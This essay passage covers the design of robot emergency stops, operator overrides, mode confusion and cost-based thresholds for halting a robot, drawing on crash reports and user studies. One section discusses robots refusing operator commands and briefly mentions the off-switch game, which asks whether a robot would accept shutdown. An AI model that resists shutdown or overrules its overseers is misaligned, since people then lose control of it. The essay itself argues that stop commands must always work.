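Staying still was also harmful in this case, because the car had finally stopped with one of its tyres on the woman's leg. Rescuers arrived about eight minutes after the collision and asked the remote staff to keep the car where it was while they freed her. The rescuers could see how she was trapped, which neither the software nor the remote staff could reliably determine.

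### Stopping in steps

These cases suggest designing a stop as a series of steps instead of a single action. The robot can slow down, hold its position, retreat to a safe state or cut its power.

| Step | What triggers it | Who chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | A person comes nearer, or the robot does something unfamiliar but not obviously dangerous | An automatic safety function or the operator |
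| Hold | A person comes too close, the robot may have touched someone, or the operator presses stop | An automatic safety function or the operator |
| Retreat to a safe state | Staying put is dangerous, for example on a railway crossing or with a low battery in flight | The robot in cases its designers have tested, but a human after possible contact with a person |
| Cut power | The robot is stable, or an earlier step has failed | The safety controller |

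Holding means different things for different machines. A humanoid must keep balancing, a drone must hover, and a surgical robot must keep its grip. A car can stay still with its brakes on.

A robot doesn't need to go through every step. An arm bolted to the floor can usually cut power immediately. The Cruise car should have held its position after the impact and waited for someone to find out where the woman was. A humanoid might hold its balance, put down its load, kneel and then cut its power, unless someone is standing where it would kneel.

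The safety controller also needs a way to detect when a step has failed. It can start a timer when the robot begins to kneel and cut the power when the time runs out, even if the robot's main software requests more time. This way, the controller does not rely on software that may have caused the problem. If the time limit is too short, a working robot will lose power halfway down and fall, but a longer limit gives a faulty robot more time to hit someone. A drone cannot use the same rule in the air, because cutting its power would make it fall.

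One objection is that a frightened person will respond more slowly if they have to choose between several kinds of stop. Exponent's report for Cruise divides a driver's response into detecting a hazard, identifying it, deciding what to do and acting. Attentive drivers take 1.1 to 1.6 seconds on average to respond to a hazard they expect, but about 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected one at night. The obvious response for a driver is usually to brake, but an operator with four buttons would also have to work out which one suits a robot they don't understand.

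But the operator can start a multi-step stop with one button and let the machine choose the sequence. This fits ISO 13850's requirement that nobody should have to consider the effects of an emergency stop before using it. An operator who has time to think can still use a separate control to slow the robot down.

The machine may choose badly, as the Cruise car did. Designers can reduce this risk by basing the choice on a few simple measurements, such as whether the robot is upright and whether it may have touched something, and by making the robot hold still when those measurements conflict. They could also let a second press cut the power immediately, in case the first sequence is making things worse. But a frightened person may press the button several times without intending to cut the power, and a humanoid that could have knelt would then collapse.

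During a stop in steps, an operator who sees a humanoid bend its knees and reach towards the floor may think it has ignored the command, and may run in to pull the tote away just where the robot is about to kneel. Operators therefore need to practise the whole sequence, and a light or spoken message should confirm that the robot has received the command and is stopping.

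## Overrides that do not shut the robot down

An operator who sees the warehouse robot back away from its box may only want it to wait while someone checks the floor. The emergency stop is a poor control for that. MiR's *Emergency stop*, a page from a manual for mobile robots, warns that a button pressed too many times may fail in a real emergency, and advises using the robot's ordinary interface when there is no emergency. Depending on the robot, that interface may offer several milder overrides.

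| Override | What the operator might want from the warehouse robot | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Wait here | Someone presses resume |
| Veto | Don't put the box down here | The robot chooses another action |
| Redirect | Go round by the next aisle | The robot reaches the new waypoint |
| Temporary limit | Move at half speed for now | The limit expires or the operator lifts it |
| Takeover | Let the operator steer | The operator hands control back |

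A pause requires the least from the operator, who doesn't need to know what is wrong or what the robot should do instead. A veto blocks one action, but the same controller then chooses the next one, which may be no better. An operator who redirects the robot has to know that the new route is clear. A temporary speed limit helps while the operator is still unsure, because a slower robot needs less distance to stop.

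To take over a robot, a person needs a good view, some practice and a working connection. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023) describes a 60-minute underground competition run in which one person supervised a team of robots and took over five times. One attempt failed because the connection kept dropping while the supervisor tried to drive a robot down the stairs beside a subway platform.

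A robot can have separate controls for pausing it and cutting its power. *NimbRo wins ANA Avatar XPRIZE Immersive Telepresence Competition* (2023) describes a remotely controlled robot with a wireless stop that makes its arms hold their position. Helpers can then move the arms by hand and push the robot around. A separate button on the robot cuts battery power to everything, including the sensors and the computer.

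### Six levels of intervention

Herrmann calls the capacity for such overrides "intervenability". He uses "intervention" to mean a change to an automated system's behavior that lasts for a limited time or applies to a single case, after which the system carries on as before. He sorts interventions into six levels by the mental effort they require, using a self-parking car to explain the lower ones.

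At level 1, the driver pauses the car while small children walk past. At level 2, she takes the wheel to keep it off the soft ground around a tree. At level 3, she leaves the car in charge but tells it to turn further from the tree this time. She could also stand between the car and the tree so that the car's sensors detect an obstacle, though Herrmann admits this would take courage.

His examples of the higher levels come mainly from heating, garden watering and household appliances, but the car can illustrate them too. At level 4, the driver would try a larger turning distance and see whether the car still fitted into the space. At level 5, she would set that distance for the coming week. At level 6, she would change it for several cars sharing a car park and would have to work out whether they would block one another.

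Herrmann derived this order from a theory of how people plan their actions, not from experiments. He places a takeover at level 2 because people can rely on routines that take little thought. That is plausible for a driver who parks every day, but much less so for someone steering a robot down a staircase through a poor video link.

### Does the cost of restarting put people off?

Herrmann also argues that people avoid the emergency stop because it interrupts work and makes them restart the system. Instead, he says, they let the machine carry on or find an unofficial way around the problem. He offers no data for this, and the evidence from other sources is indirect.

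Restarting can be slow. *On restart of automated manufacturing systems* explains that an error can leave the control system out of sync with the physical equipment, for example when a part has come loose, and that an operator usually has to help resynchronize them.

People also take risks to avoid stoppages. Toulouse (2002), in *Accident risks in disturbance recovery in an automated batch‐production system*, interviewed workers at an industrial bakery and traced some of their accident risks to the need to act quickly before production shut down. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *moving parts of machines* describes a Swedish study in which someone had disabled or bypassed a safety device in 12 of 75 accidents with automated machines, often because they would not accept a delay. Hoshi and Sugimoto (2015), in *A consideration of the operation of automatic production machines*, report 23 deaths involving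 industrial robots in Japan from 2000 to 2009, 18 of which happened while workers were troubleshooting live machines.

These workers were mostly clearing jams and keeping production going. None of the studies measured how often someone decided against an emergency stop because of the restart, and people can hesitate for other reasons. *Somatic Safety* (Benford, Caleb-Solly et al., 2025) describes workshops in which dancers improvised with robot arms while colleagues held the stop buttons. One colleague worried about shutting down a robot while a dancer was "having a great time". A pause that is easy to undo would help with both that worry and slow restarts, so Herrmann's remedy may be sound even if his explanation is incomplete.

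### Who is in control

After an override, the operator and people nearby need to know whether the robot will move by itself. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) collects 361 requirements from standards, technical reports and research papers. One requires a robot to notify its operator when a safety-critical operation changes mode. Another requires the system to indicate whether the human or the machine should perform an operation at a given time.

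Mode confusion occurs when a person mistakes which mode a machine is in, for example by thinking a paused robot has shut down. OSHA's *Accident Report Detail* describes an accident of this kind. A palletizer that stacked bags of sugar had jammed and stopped, and a worker went in to clear it. A crooked bag was apparently blocking a safety light beam. When he straightened the bag, the machine started, knocked him down and crushed him until his body apparently blocked a beam and stopped it again. He survived with several fractures, including to his jaw and leg.

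The palletizer had paused only until the beam cleared, but the worker went in as if it would stay still. OSHA attributed the accident to inadequate safeguards against an accidental start. Accidents like this are common with automated machines. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia, a machine part started unexpectedly in 84% of the 177 accidents in another Swedish study, though not every unexpected start involves mode confusion.

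Indicator lights can help, but only if people know what the colours mean. Hoshi and Sugimoto cite a 2011 survey of people attending lectures on machine safety in Japan. Green was the colour for normal operation in 59.5% of answers and for a stopped machine in 13.5%. A worker who moves to another factory may therefore find that a green light means the opposite of what they expect. A short message such as "Paused: will move when you press resume" would be clearer.

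### What happens when the operator lets go

The operator also has to know what happens when an override ends. *Light Communication for Controlling Industrial Robots* (2022) describes the dead-man button on the handheld controls of many industrial robots. The robot can move only while someone holds the button down, so letting go stops it.

The automatic braking system in trucks sometimes brakes needlessly when a car joins the motorway close in front, so some drivers switch it off and forget to switch it back on. Herrmann proposes a button that would turn the system off only for a set time, after which it would come back on and signal that it had done so. This suits a safety function, because the truck is protected again even if the driver forgets. A robot arm that restarted this way could hit someone who was still reaching into it.

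Designers also need to plan for a lost connection. If the link fails while someone is driving the warehouse robot remotely, the robot could stop, carry out the last command or return to its own plan. Stopping is usually the best choice, and the operator should know before taking over what the robot will do.

### Checking before the robot resumes

Doosan Robotics' *Function of Operator Intervention* describes a feature that pauses a robot arm and lets the operator move it by hand. When the operator finishes, the controller checks the arm's position before it resumes. If the tool is more than 20 centimetres from where it stopped, or any joint has turned beyond its limit, the controller prompts the operator to correct the position. The limit is 10 degrees for the first three joints, 30 for the fourth and fifth, and 60 for the sixth.

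The limits are probably tighter near the base because a small turn there moves the whole arm. If the arm reaches out one metre, a 10-degree turn at the base moves the tool about 17 centimetres, while the same turn at the last joint mainly rotates the tool in place.

However, this check only compares the arm's current position with its earlier one, so it would not detect that someone had moved the workpiece or left a hand on the bench. Universal Robots' *Ignoring Robot Stops* therefore also requires people to remove the obstacle after a collision and make sure everyone is out of the way before the robot resumes.

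A mobile robot has more to check after a pause. While the warehouse robot waits for a colleague to mop the floor, someone else may park a pallet behind it. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, note that a target can become outdated even in the time a robot takes to sense and compute. A pause may last much longer, so the robot should discard any movements it planned beforehand, look at its surroundings again and make a new plan. With a learned policy, that plan may differ from the old one, so the robot should display it before moving. Otherwise the operator may press resume and immediately face another unfamiliar action.

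### When someone says "stop"

A spoken command is convenient for someone whose hands are full, but its meaning can be unclear. *Making Sense of Stop* (2021) examined 208 twenty-minute trials in which people directed a small wheeled robot through an unfamiliar building. The robot appeared autonomous, but one experimenter interpreted the instructions and another drove it with a joystick.

The researchers classified 132 uses of "stop".

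| How people used "stop" | Uses |
|---|---|
| To halt the robot during a movement, often to look at something new | 59 |
| Within the original instruction, such as "stop at wall" | 38 |
| To halt a movement and then correct the instruction or try another approach | 12 |
| Just after the robot had finished | 14 |
| While answering a question from the robot | 9 |

In one of the corrections, a person told the robot to go straight for five feet, said "stop", and then told it to go east for five feet instead. In another trial, a person interrupted the robot's full turn to send it towards a red bucket that had appeared in a photograph. The original instruction wasn't wrong, but the person had found something more interesting.

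A moving robot should halt at once in both cases and then work out what the person meant. The researchers recommend comparing the next instruction with the interrupted one to see whether it changes only a detail. But a robot that halts whenever it hears "stop" would also halt too early when told to "go to the end of the hallway and stop at the wall", though this needless halt usually does little harm.

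The researchers had to infer what people meant from what they said next, and describe their counts as rough. The robot was also slow and far from its operator, so the trials provide little evidence about what people shout when a machine is about to hit them. In that situation, people may shout "no", "hey" or a colleague's name.

Speech recognition can also fail or take too long. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) analyses a robot that helps position patients for breast scans and accepts spoken stop requests. It rates a stop triggered by a misheard word as a low risk and a late stop as a high risk. It proposes sending stop requests through a safety-rated channel with a guaranteed response time. Spoken commands can supplement a stop button, but people still need the button.

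### Should a robot ever refuse?

A simple rule would be that a robot always obeys commands towards caution, such as "stop" or "slow down", but checks commands to proceed against its own sensors. Hoshi and Sugimoto's basic model of machine safety leads to this rule. A machine may run only when a person wants it to and the machine has confirmed that running is safe:

run = intention AND safety

The machine needs both conditions to start and stops if either one fails. The model treats stop and start commands differently because an unnecessary stop interrupts production, while a late stop or a hasty start can injure someone. Hoshi and Sugimoto conclude that a person who is unsure should stop the machine early.

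Operators sometimes give dangerous commands to proceed. *NimbRo Rescue* (2018) describes a disaster-response competition in which an operator triggered the wrong motion, and the team admits that its interface had no protection against such mistakes. In Austin, a remote worker's wrong answer led a driverless car to pass a stopped school bus. Checking commands against the robot's sensor data might catch some of these errors, but only if the sensors have detected the danger.

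Some robots already refuse commands in a limited way. When the dancers in the workshops pushed a robot arm too fast, it locked and ended the dance. They found this frustrating because they couldn't feel the limit coming. Benford and colleagues suggest that an arm should resist more and more as it approaches its limit, so that people learn where the limit is.

The rule fails when someone is trapped. If the warehouse robot's arm has pinned a worker's hand, a colleague may command the arm to back away. This is a command to move, so the robot checks its sensors, detects a person touching the arm and stays still. The palletizer accident ended similarly, with the machine halted and the worker waiting for rescue.

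Stopping can also be more dangerous than continuing, as when a driverless car is on a railway crossing or a humanoid robot is in the middle of a step. For humanoids, *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) specifies that a stop command must bring the robot to a balanced standstill and keep it still until someone resets it.

Designers could amend the rule so that a cautious command takes the robot to the nearest safe state. On a railway crossing, the robot would drive clear and then stop. To free a trapped person, the robot would need a separate release control that moves the arm slowly and gently while someone who can see the hand holds down a button. The usual sensor check would not block this control.

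Every exception also makes it possible for the robot to keep moving when it should stop, as the Cruise car did after its collision. Designers should therefore keep the exceptions few, test them beforehand, and not let a learned policy add new ones during operation. Mavridou and colleagues' interviews with five specialists raised situations in which a robot must temporarily overrule a human, especially under time pressure. Herrmann would likewise let a system end an intervention that might become dangerous. Both ideas depend on the robot judging the danger correctly, and an operator who overrides the robot may doubt that it can.

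The same problem affects commands to proceed. If the robot mistakes glare on dry concrete for a spill, a sensor check that no one can override would prevent it from accepting a correction from someone standing there. The robot could instead show the operator what it has detected, ask them to confirm that the floor is dry, and then cross slowly. It should not accept an assurance that the way is clear when the detected object might be a person.

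Robots that learn from their operators face a further difficulty, because the operators' corrections are often poor. *Q-OIL* therefore treats corrections during training as soft guidance, so the robot can learn to act differently from its supervisor. Researchers use a mathematical model called the off-switch game to study whether such a robot would have reason to accept being switched off. On a warehouse floor, however, a stop command should work regardless of how reliable the robot estimates its operator to be.

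## Telling an unfamiliar action from a wrong one

The operator in the warehouse is surprised because they expected the robot to carry its box all the way to the loading bay. That expectation comes from a mental model, a person's working idea of what the robot can do and how it behaves. *Natural Language Interaction to Facilitate Mental Models of Remote Robots* (2020) distinguishes understanding what a robot does (functional) from understanding how it works (structural). An operator who knows only that the robot delivers boxes cannot explain a box on the floor, but one who also knows that its cameras detect water may think of a spill.

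Operators have expectations about the robot and its surroundings. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) assumes that a person has beliefs about both, while the robot stores its own estimate of where objects are. An operator may therefore be surprised because their beliefs about the robot or its surroundings are wrong, or because the robot's estimate is wrong. An operator watching from the far end of an aisle can't tell which of these is the cause.

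People form mental models of a robot before they see it work, and don't always correct them afterwards. *Singing the Body Electric* (2024) cites earlier research in which people expected robots that speak to be better at handling objects, although the two abilities are unrelated. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's abilities to be correlated even after seeing evidence that they aren't. An operator who has watched a robot steer neatly around pallets may therefore trust its grip too much.

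An accurate mental model helps people work with a flawed machine. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a study in which people played a battle game with AIs that researchers had sabotaged. One AI stopped attacking whenever an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of soldiers. Players who understood this flaw knew when to switch the AI off and could use their own soldiers to lure enemies out of that corner.

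A software update can make this knowledge out of date. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes an online game in which players judged whether objects were defective. They could accept an AI's answer, which earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong, or work out the answer themselves, which earned nothing. To make money, they had to learn which objects the AI got wrong, such as blue squares. Halfway through the 150 rounds, the researchers raised the AI's accuracy from 80% to 85%. When the updated AI made mistakes on new kinds of objects, players did worse than they would have with the old one. An update to a learned policy could mislead a robot's operator in the same way.

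### What operators look for

Operators often rely on a few visible signs of trouble, each of which can also have a harmless explanation.

| Sign | Possible fault | Possible good reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stalling | The controller has frozen | The robot is waiting for someone to pass |
| Repetition | The same grasp keeps failing | The robot is improving its grip with each attempt |
| Closeness to an obstacle | The robot has not detected the rack | The aisle is narrow |
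| Departure from the displayed plan | The robot has lost track of its position | The robot has found a spill and changed its route |

Automatic supervisors can misread these signs too. *Body and Soul* (2026) tested an AI model, Astra, as the supervisor of a robot controller made by Xiaomi. In one run, Astra told the robot to fetch a spatula that it was already using to stir corn, possibly because of a false alarm that the robot had stalled. Astra rescued many tasks, including 24 of the 50 that the controller alone had failed because it did not carry out the movements properly. But under supervision, the robot failed 11 tasks that it had completed alone, and Astra had intervened in all 11.

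Some errors give no clear sign until later. Stiber and colleagues found that the coffee robot's customers reacted to an error 18.8 seconds, on average, after they could first have recognised it, though this varied widely. In one case, the robot dropped a coffee capsule, made the movements for loading it anyway, closed the machine and brewed plain hot water. Customers' reactions often became more explicit as the consequences of an error built up. An operator who waits for such consequences will be surer that something is wrong, but may be too late to prevent harm.

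*EgoOddball* (2026), which examines early warnings of robot failure, distinguishes between rare actions, violated expectations, task errors and future failures. It also suggests that a warning system may sometimes need to withhold judgement when its view is blocked or its data is old. A human operator may have to do the same, although the robot keeps moving in the meantime.

### A study of four simulated tunnels

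The tunnel study by Jiang and colleagues, published in January 2026, provides the most direct evidence on how operators use these signs. The 27 participants were staff and PhD students from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and Monash University. Eleven were novices, eleven had some knowledge of AI and robotics, and five were experienced with the simulator or with AI and robotics. They used their one intervention per tunnel to give the simulated robot a new point to drive to.

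The researchers had recorded the robot's movements beforehand, so every participant saw the same behaviour until they intervened. They had built a failure into each tunnel. The robot got stuck in a narrow passage in the first and at a dead end in the second. It took the long, explored tunnel instead of the short, new one in the third. It struggled with a slope and then got stuck near an obstacle in the fourth. The simulation stopped when a participant intervened, and the researchers later ran it forward to see how much ground the robot would have covered.

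Novices stepped in earliest and described obvious signs, such as a robot that had stopped, was close to a wall or had gone back the way it came. More experienced participants gave the robot longer to recover. One person with intermediate experience waited 10 to 20 seconds because the robot sometimes solved a problem in that time. The screen also showed the robot's planned path, but none of the quoted comments mentions a departure from it.

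The robot explored significantly more ground with help from the intermediate and experienced groups than it did alone, but not with help from the novices. Timing was only part of the difference, because the experienced participants also chose better directions. In the first tunnel, the other groups often sent the robot into the narrow passage where it was likely to get stuck.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their skill. On a scale from 1 to 10, novices rated their confidence in their interventions at 7.0 on average and experienced participants at 6.8. The intermediate group averaged only 4.2, although their interventions worked better than the novices'. Only 19 of the 27 participants answered this question.

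In the third tunnel, the robot did better without human help. It gave participants few of the usual signs of trouble, which may be why so few noticed its late wrong turn.

The study's five experienced participants are too few to represent experts generally, and its simulated tunnels lacked many of the uncertainties of real ones. People who can intervene only once may save their chance or use it just because they have it. Because every tunnel contained a planned failure, the study cannot show how often people would interrupt a robot that was going to succeed. The statistical analysis appears to treat each person's four missions as independent, which would make the differences between groups look more certain than they are. Novices' help may have had some benefit, even though the study found no significant one.

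### Sixteen real search missions

The simulator used the same navigation software as real robots that CSIRO had developed for an underground search competition. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) covers 16 missions with those robots. Four were hour-long runs in caves, in which operators steered robots by hand for less than nine minutes in total. The other 12 were half-hour runs on an outdoor course, where three or four robots searched for 16 objects, such as ropes, helmets and a survivor dummy.

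An expert operator could direct the robots in half of the outdoor missions, but could only watch and confirm the objects they detected in the other half. The teams found 90 of 96 objects with an operator's direction and 81 without it. Most of the difference came from one pair of missions on a course where an added obstacle had left a narrow gap. The team found 14 objects when the operator helped the robots past such tight places, and seven when the robots worked alone.

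Safety observers followed the robots and could press an emergency stop if a robot was about to hurt someone or damage itself, an object or a building. The researchers counted two safety events when an operator directed the robots and three when no operator did, too few to show which arrangement was safer.

Each of the two operators had taken part in about 100 earlier runs, but the robots still surprised them. During one mission, an operator thought the robots had chosen paths that would leave too little time to cover the course. The robots covered it quickly, and he said afterwards, "I think I predicted incorrectly." In an earlier cave run, operators who lacked confidence in the robots had taken control and rolled them, damaging the hardware. One operator also said that a bad mood made him want to intervene more.

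Operators were sometimes right to be suspicious. One would have steered a four-legged robot away from some grass, but the rules did not allow it, and the robot walked in and fell.

These results come from two men who knew the system well, so they are little evidence of how an ordinary warehouse worker would do. The operators also directed the robots on each course before watching them explore it on their own, so they already knew the course when they judged the robots' choices.

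### How much a surprise reveals

Suppose an operator sees 10,000 robot actions, of which 1% are wrong, and that 80% of the wrong actions and 5% of the right ones look unfamiliar. These numbers are invented to illustrate the calculation.

| | Wrong actions | Right actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| Familiar | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

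Of the 575 unfamiliar actions, 80 (about 14%) are wrong. Most errors are unfamiliar actions, but right actions are so much more common that they make up most of the unfamiliar ones too. Unfamiliarity is still useful evidence of an error, since only about 0.2% of the familiar actions are wrong.

Now suppose a more capable robot makes the same number of errors, but 20% of its right actions look unfamiliar. The operator sees 1,980 unfamiliar actions that are right and the same 80 that are wrong, so an unfamiliar action is now wrong only about 4% of the time.

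In general, if w is the share of actions that are wrong, u the share of wrong actions that look unfamiliar and r the share of right actions that do, the chance that an unfamiliar action is wrong is

P = wu / (wu + (1 − w)r)

*Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) showed that even a good detector of impending car crashes would give mostly false alarms, because crashes are rare.

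Waymo (2016) told California's vehicle regulator that the test drivers in its driverless cars take control if they have any doubt about safety. Engineers then simulate what the car would have done if the driver had not taken over. Korosec (2016), in *Humans Saved Google's Self-Driving Cars From 13 Accidents*, described an earlier report, from when Waymo was still part of Google. In that report, the simulations predicted that the car would have hit something in 13 of 69 safety takeovers, or 19%.

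*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) reported a far lower figure for 2019, with contact predicted after less than 0.1% of takeovers. But it counted every takeover, and only a tiny fraction were for safety reasons, so comparing the two figures doesn't show how much the cars improved.

Neither figure measures how often a surprising action is wrong, because drivers also take over for other reasons, such as a reckless motorist nearby. A car can also make a mistake without hitting anything. According to the campaign group Consumer Watchdog, Google said that in the other 56 safety takeovers it had found behaviour that could cause a collision elsewhere, including problems recognising traffic lights and yielding to pedestrians.

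### When the robot knows more than the operator

The second calculation suggests a broader argument about increasingly capable robots:

1. A more capable robot more often uses information or skills that its operator doesn't know about.
2. More of its right actions therefore look unfamiliar.
3. Its wrong actions do not become common enough, or surprising enough, to make up for this.
4. An unfamiliar action is therefore less likely to be wrong than it was with a less capable robot.

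A capable robot need not surprise its operator, so the second premise does not always follow from the first. After watching another mission, one of Robinson and colleagues' two operators said that the robots "did exactly what I would have done". Operators also learn, and both came to trust the robots more after watching them work alone. The second premise is most plausible when a robot's abilities change faster than its operator can learn them, for example because it is updated frequently or often starts new jobs.

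A more serious objection to the third premise is that people send more capable robots into more varied places, where the robots may also make more errors. Chris Urmson, who then led Google's driverless car project, warned that safety takeovers might increase as the cars entered more complex environments. On the search course, one narrow gap halved the number of objects the robots found without help.

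The next table keeps the invented figures for the more capable robot and changes only its error rate.

| Share of all actions that are wrong | Chance that an unfamiliar action is wrong |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4% |
| 4% | 14% |
| 10% | 31% |

If the error rate rises from 1% to about 4%, an unfamiliar action is as likely to be wrong as it was with the less capable robot. At 10%, it is more than twice as likely to be wrong. So the conclusion doesn't hold for every capable robot, and an operator should be more suspicious when a robot has just started working somewhere new.

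Even so, an unfamiliar action is weaker evidence of error when the robot is more capable. The less capable robot's wrong actions were 16 times as likely as its right ones to look unfamiliar (80% against 5%). The more capable robot's wrong actions are only four times as likely to do so (80% against 20%), whatever its error rate. The operator therefore has to rely more on other evidence, such as how often the robot has failed in similar places.

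Errors may also become harder to notice. If, at the original error rate, only 40% of the capable robot's wrong actions looked unfamiliar, an unfamiliar action would be wrong 2% of the time. But the operator would see nothing unusual in 60 of every 100 errors, instead of 20. A low error rate among unfamiliar actions therefore doesn't show that the robot is safer, because the operator may be missing more errors.

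Whether to halt the robot depends on how much harm each mistake would do, as well as on these percentages. It may be acceptable to let the robot continue with a 4% chance of dropping a box, but not with the same chance of hitting someone.

### Judging by resemblance or by limits

It is natural to judge a robot's unfamiliar action by asking whether a person would have done the same, especially if the robot looks or behaves like a person. *Why robots should be technical* (2020) argues that human-like social robots lead inexperienced users to apply what they know about people, and so to form faulty mental models of the robots.

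One customer distrusted the coffee robot because it picked up the capsule first, while the customer would have started with the cup. The order makes no difference as long as both are in place before the coffee flows. A robot may also have different abilities from a person. A person could easily walk through the grass where the four-legged robot fell, so the operator needed to know what that particular robot could do.

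The alternative is to ask whether the action stays within limits that someone set beforehand.

| Limit | What the operator checks | A breach by the warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Can it stop in the space available? | It reverses quickly towards a blind corner |
| Force | Could it damage what it touches? | It keeps pushing after its arm meets a shelf |
| Forbidden areas | Is it going somewhere it must not? | It backs into the forklift lane |
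| Reversibility | Could someone easily undo the action? | It tips out a box of glassware |
| People nearby | Could it hit someone before it stops? | It reverses while a colleague is close behind |

An operator can often check these limits without knowing why the robot is acting strangely. Putting a box on the floor is easy to undo, and backing slowly along an empty aisle endangers nobody, whether or not there is a spill.

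During missions without an operator's direction, the safety observers on the search course let robots get stuck or make poor choices, and intervened only when damage or injury was likely. The software that paused the coffee robot when a hand entered its working space also applied a limit, and didn't have to judge whether the robot was making the coffee correctly.

Limits work only if the operator or the robot's sensors can tell when the robot breaches them. The Cruise car's software did not recognise that a woman was underneath it, and the car dragged her too slowly for a speed limit to have stopped it. Designers also have to choose sensible thresholds. If a robot had to stop whenever it moved a nearby object by more than 5 millimetres, as one rule in Fan and colleagues' tests would imply, it might never finish unpacking a crowded shelf.

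A robot can also do the wrong thing while staying within every limit. The robot that threw away a reusable thermos did not need to move fast or use much force, and someone could have taken the thermos out of the trash. The simulated robot that chose the long tunnel put nobody in danger. In such cases, it helps if the operator asks what a person would have done, as long as they compare the results and not the movements. A person asked to throw away a water bottle might use either hand, but they would not throw away a thermos.

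Operators can also turn what they learn about a robot into new limits. During one search mission, an operator saw that a playground on the course was dangerous for the robots. Once the robots had explored it well enough, he kept any others out. A less experienced operator could follow the same rule without predicting which robot would fall.

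## When to halt and when to let the task continue

An operator can rarely be sure that an unfamiliar action is wrong, so they have to decide how much suspicion is enough to halt the robot. If stopping would cause little harm or delay and the robot might crash into something expensive, a slight suspicion is enough. If the stop itself would do damage, the operator needs much better evidence.

### The halting threshold

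Let p be the probability that the action is wrong. A needless halt causes a loss C, for example because a delivery is late. A wrong action that continues causes a loss L. If the operator halts a wrong action, a loss R remains, such as damage already done and the time it takes to restart. Letting a correct action continue causes no loss.

| | The action is right | The action is wrong |
|---|---|---|
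| Halt | C | R |
| Continue | 0 | L |

On average, halting costs (1 − p)C + pR and continuing costs pL. Halting is better when

(1 − p)C + pR < pL

Collecting the terms that contain p gives the halting threshold:

p > C / (C + L − R)

The rule applies only when L is greater than R. Otherwise, halting a wrong action would prevent no loss, so there is no reason to halt it.

The following two cases use invented dollar costs. In the first, the warehouse robot has put its box down and is backing away. In the second, a two-legged robot is carrying a load up a ramp and would fall if someone stopped it, so even when halting is the right decision, it results in a large loss.

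| | Warehouse robot | Two-legged robot on a ramp |
|---|---|---|
| C, needless halt | 200 | 8,000 |
| L, wrong action continues | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| R, wrong action halted | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Halting threshold | 200/19,200 = 1% | 8,000/19,000 = 42% |
| Average cost of halting if p is 14% | 312 | 8,140 |
| Average cost of continuing if p is 14% | 2,800 | 2,800 |

In the earlier example, an unfamiliar action had a 14% chance of being wrong. At that probability, the operator should halt the warehouse robot but let the two-legged robot continue.

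Doctors have used the same reasoning since the 1970s. *The threshold model revisited* describes the probability of disease at which a doctor has no preference between treating and not treating. The harm of treating a healthy patient corresponds to C, and the benefit of treating a sick one to L − R. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, doctors may treat suspected malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want near certainty before starting chemotherapy.

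The threshold for halting can be surprisingly high when a wrong action does little harm. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) studied when an alarm should make simulated robots with learned policies reset and start their task again. It counted a reset as taking ten times as long as a typical successful attempt. Even a detector that caught every failure at the very start would have been worth using only if it interrupted no more than 2.0% to 3.3% of the successful attempts. Failures were fairly uncommon, and all of them were attempts that ran out of time, so stopping one early saved only the rest of that attempt, while a needless reset threw away a success. If the robots had been able to break things or hurt people, missing a failure could have done much more harm, and more needless halts would have been acceptable.

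### Sensitivity and criterion

In signal detection theory, an operator's mistakes depend on their sensitivity, which is how well they can tell wrong actions from right ones, and their criterion, which is how much evidence they require before halting the robot. Greater sensitivity, perhaps from a better camera view, can reduce both needless and missed halts. A lower criterion reduces missed halts but causes more needless ones.

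Suppose the operator mentally scores each action by how suspicious it looks. The scores of right actions form a bell curve, and the scores of wrong actions form another of the same width with a higher centre. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two centres in standard deviations. The criterion is the score above which the operator halts the robot.

The best criterion follows from the halting threshold. If w is the share of all actions that are wrong, the operator should halt when the evidence is more than β times as likely to come from a wrong action as from a right one, where

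β = ((1 − w)/w) × C/(L − R)

If 1% of actions are wrong, β is about 1 for the warehouse robot and 72 for the two-legged robot. In the earlier example, wrong actions were 16 times as likely as right ones to look unfamiliar. That ratio is far above β for the warehouse robot and far below it for the two-legged robot, so an unfamiliar-looking action is enough reason to halt only the warehouse robot.

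The next table shows how often an operator with the best criterion would halt each robot.

| Robot | Sensitivity (d′) | Wrong actions halted | Right actions halted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 2 | 84% | 15% |
| Warehouse | 3 | 93% | 7% |
| Two-legged | 2 | 13% | 0.1% |
| Two-legged | 3 | 53% | 0.2% |

With a sensitivity of 2, an operator who lets 87% of the two-legged robot's errors continue is making the best decisions they can. A manager who looked only at the missed halts might tell the operator to stop the robot more often, which would make the average result worse. Giving the operator a better view of the ramp would help much more.

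The error rate also affects the criterion. If the two-legged robot moved to a new site where 10% of its actions were wrong, β would fall from 72 to about 6.5, and the same unfamiliar action would justify a stop. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues found a similar effect. None of their real monitors clearly reduced losses with the stronger robots, but one did in three of six tests with policies that the researchers had weakened to fail more often.

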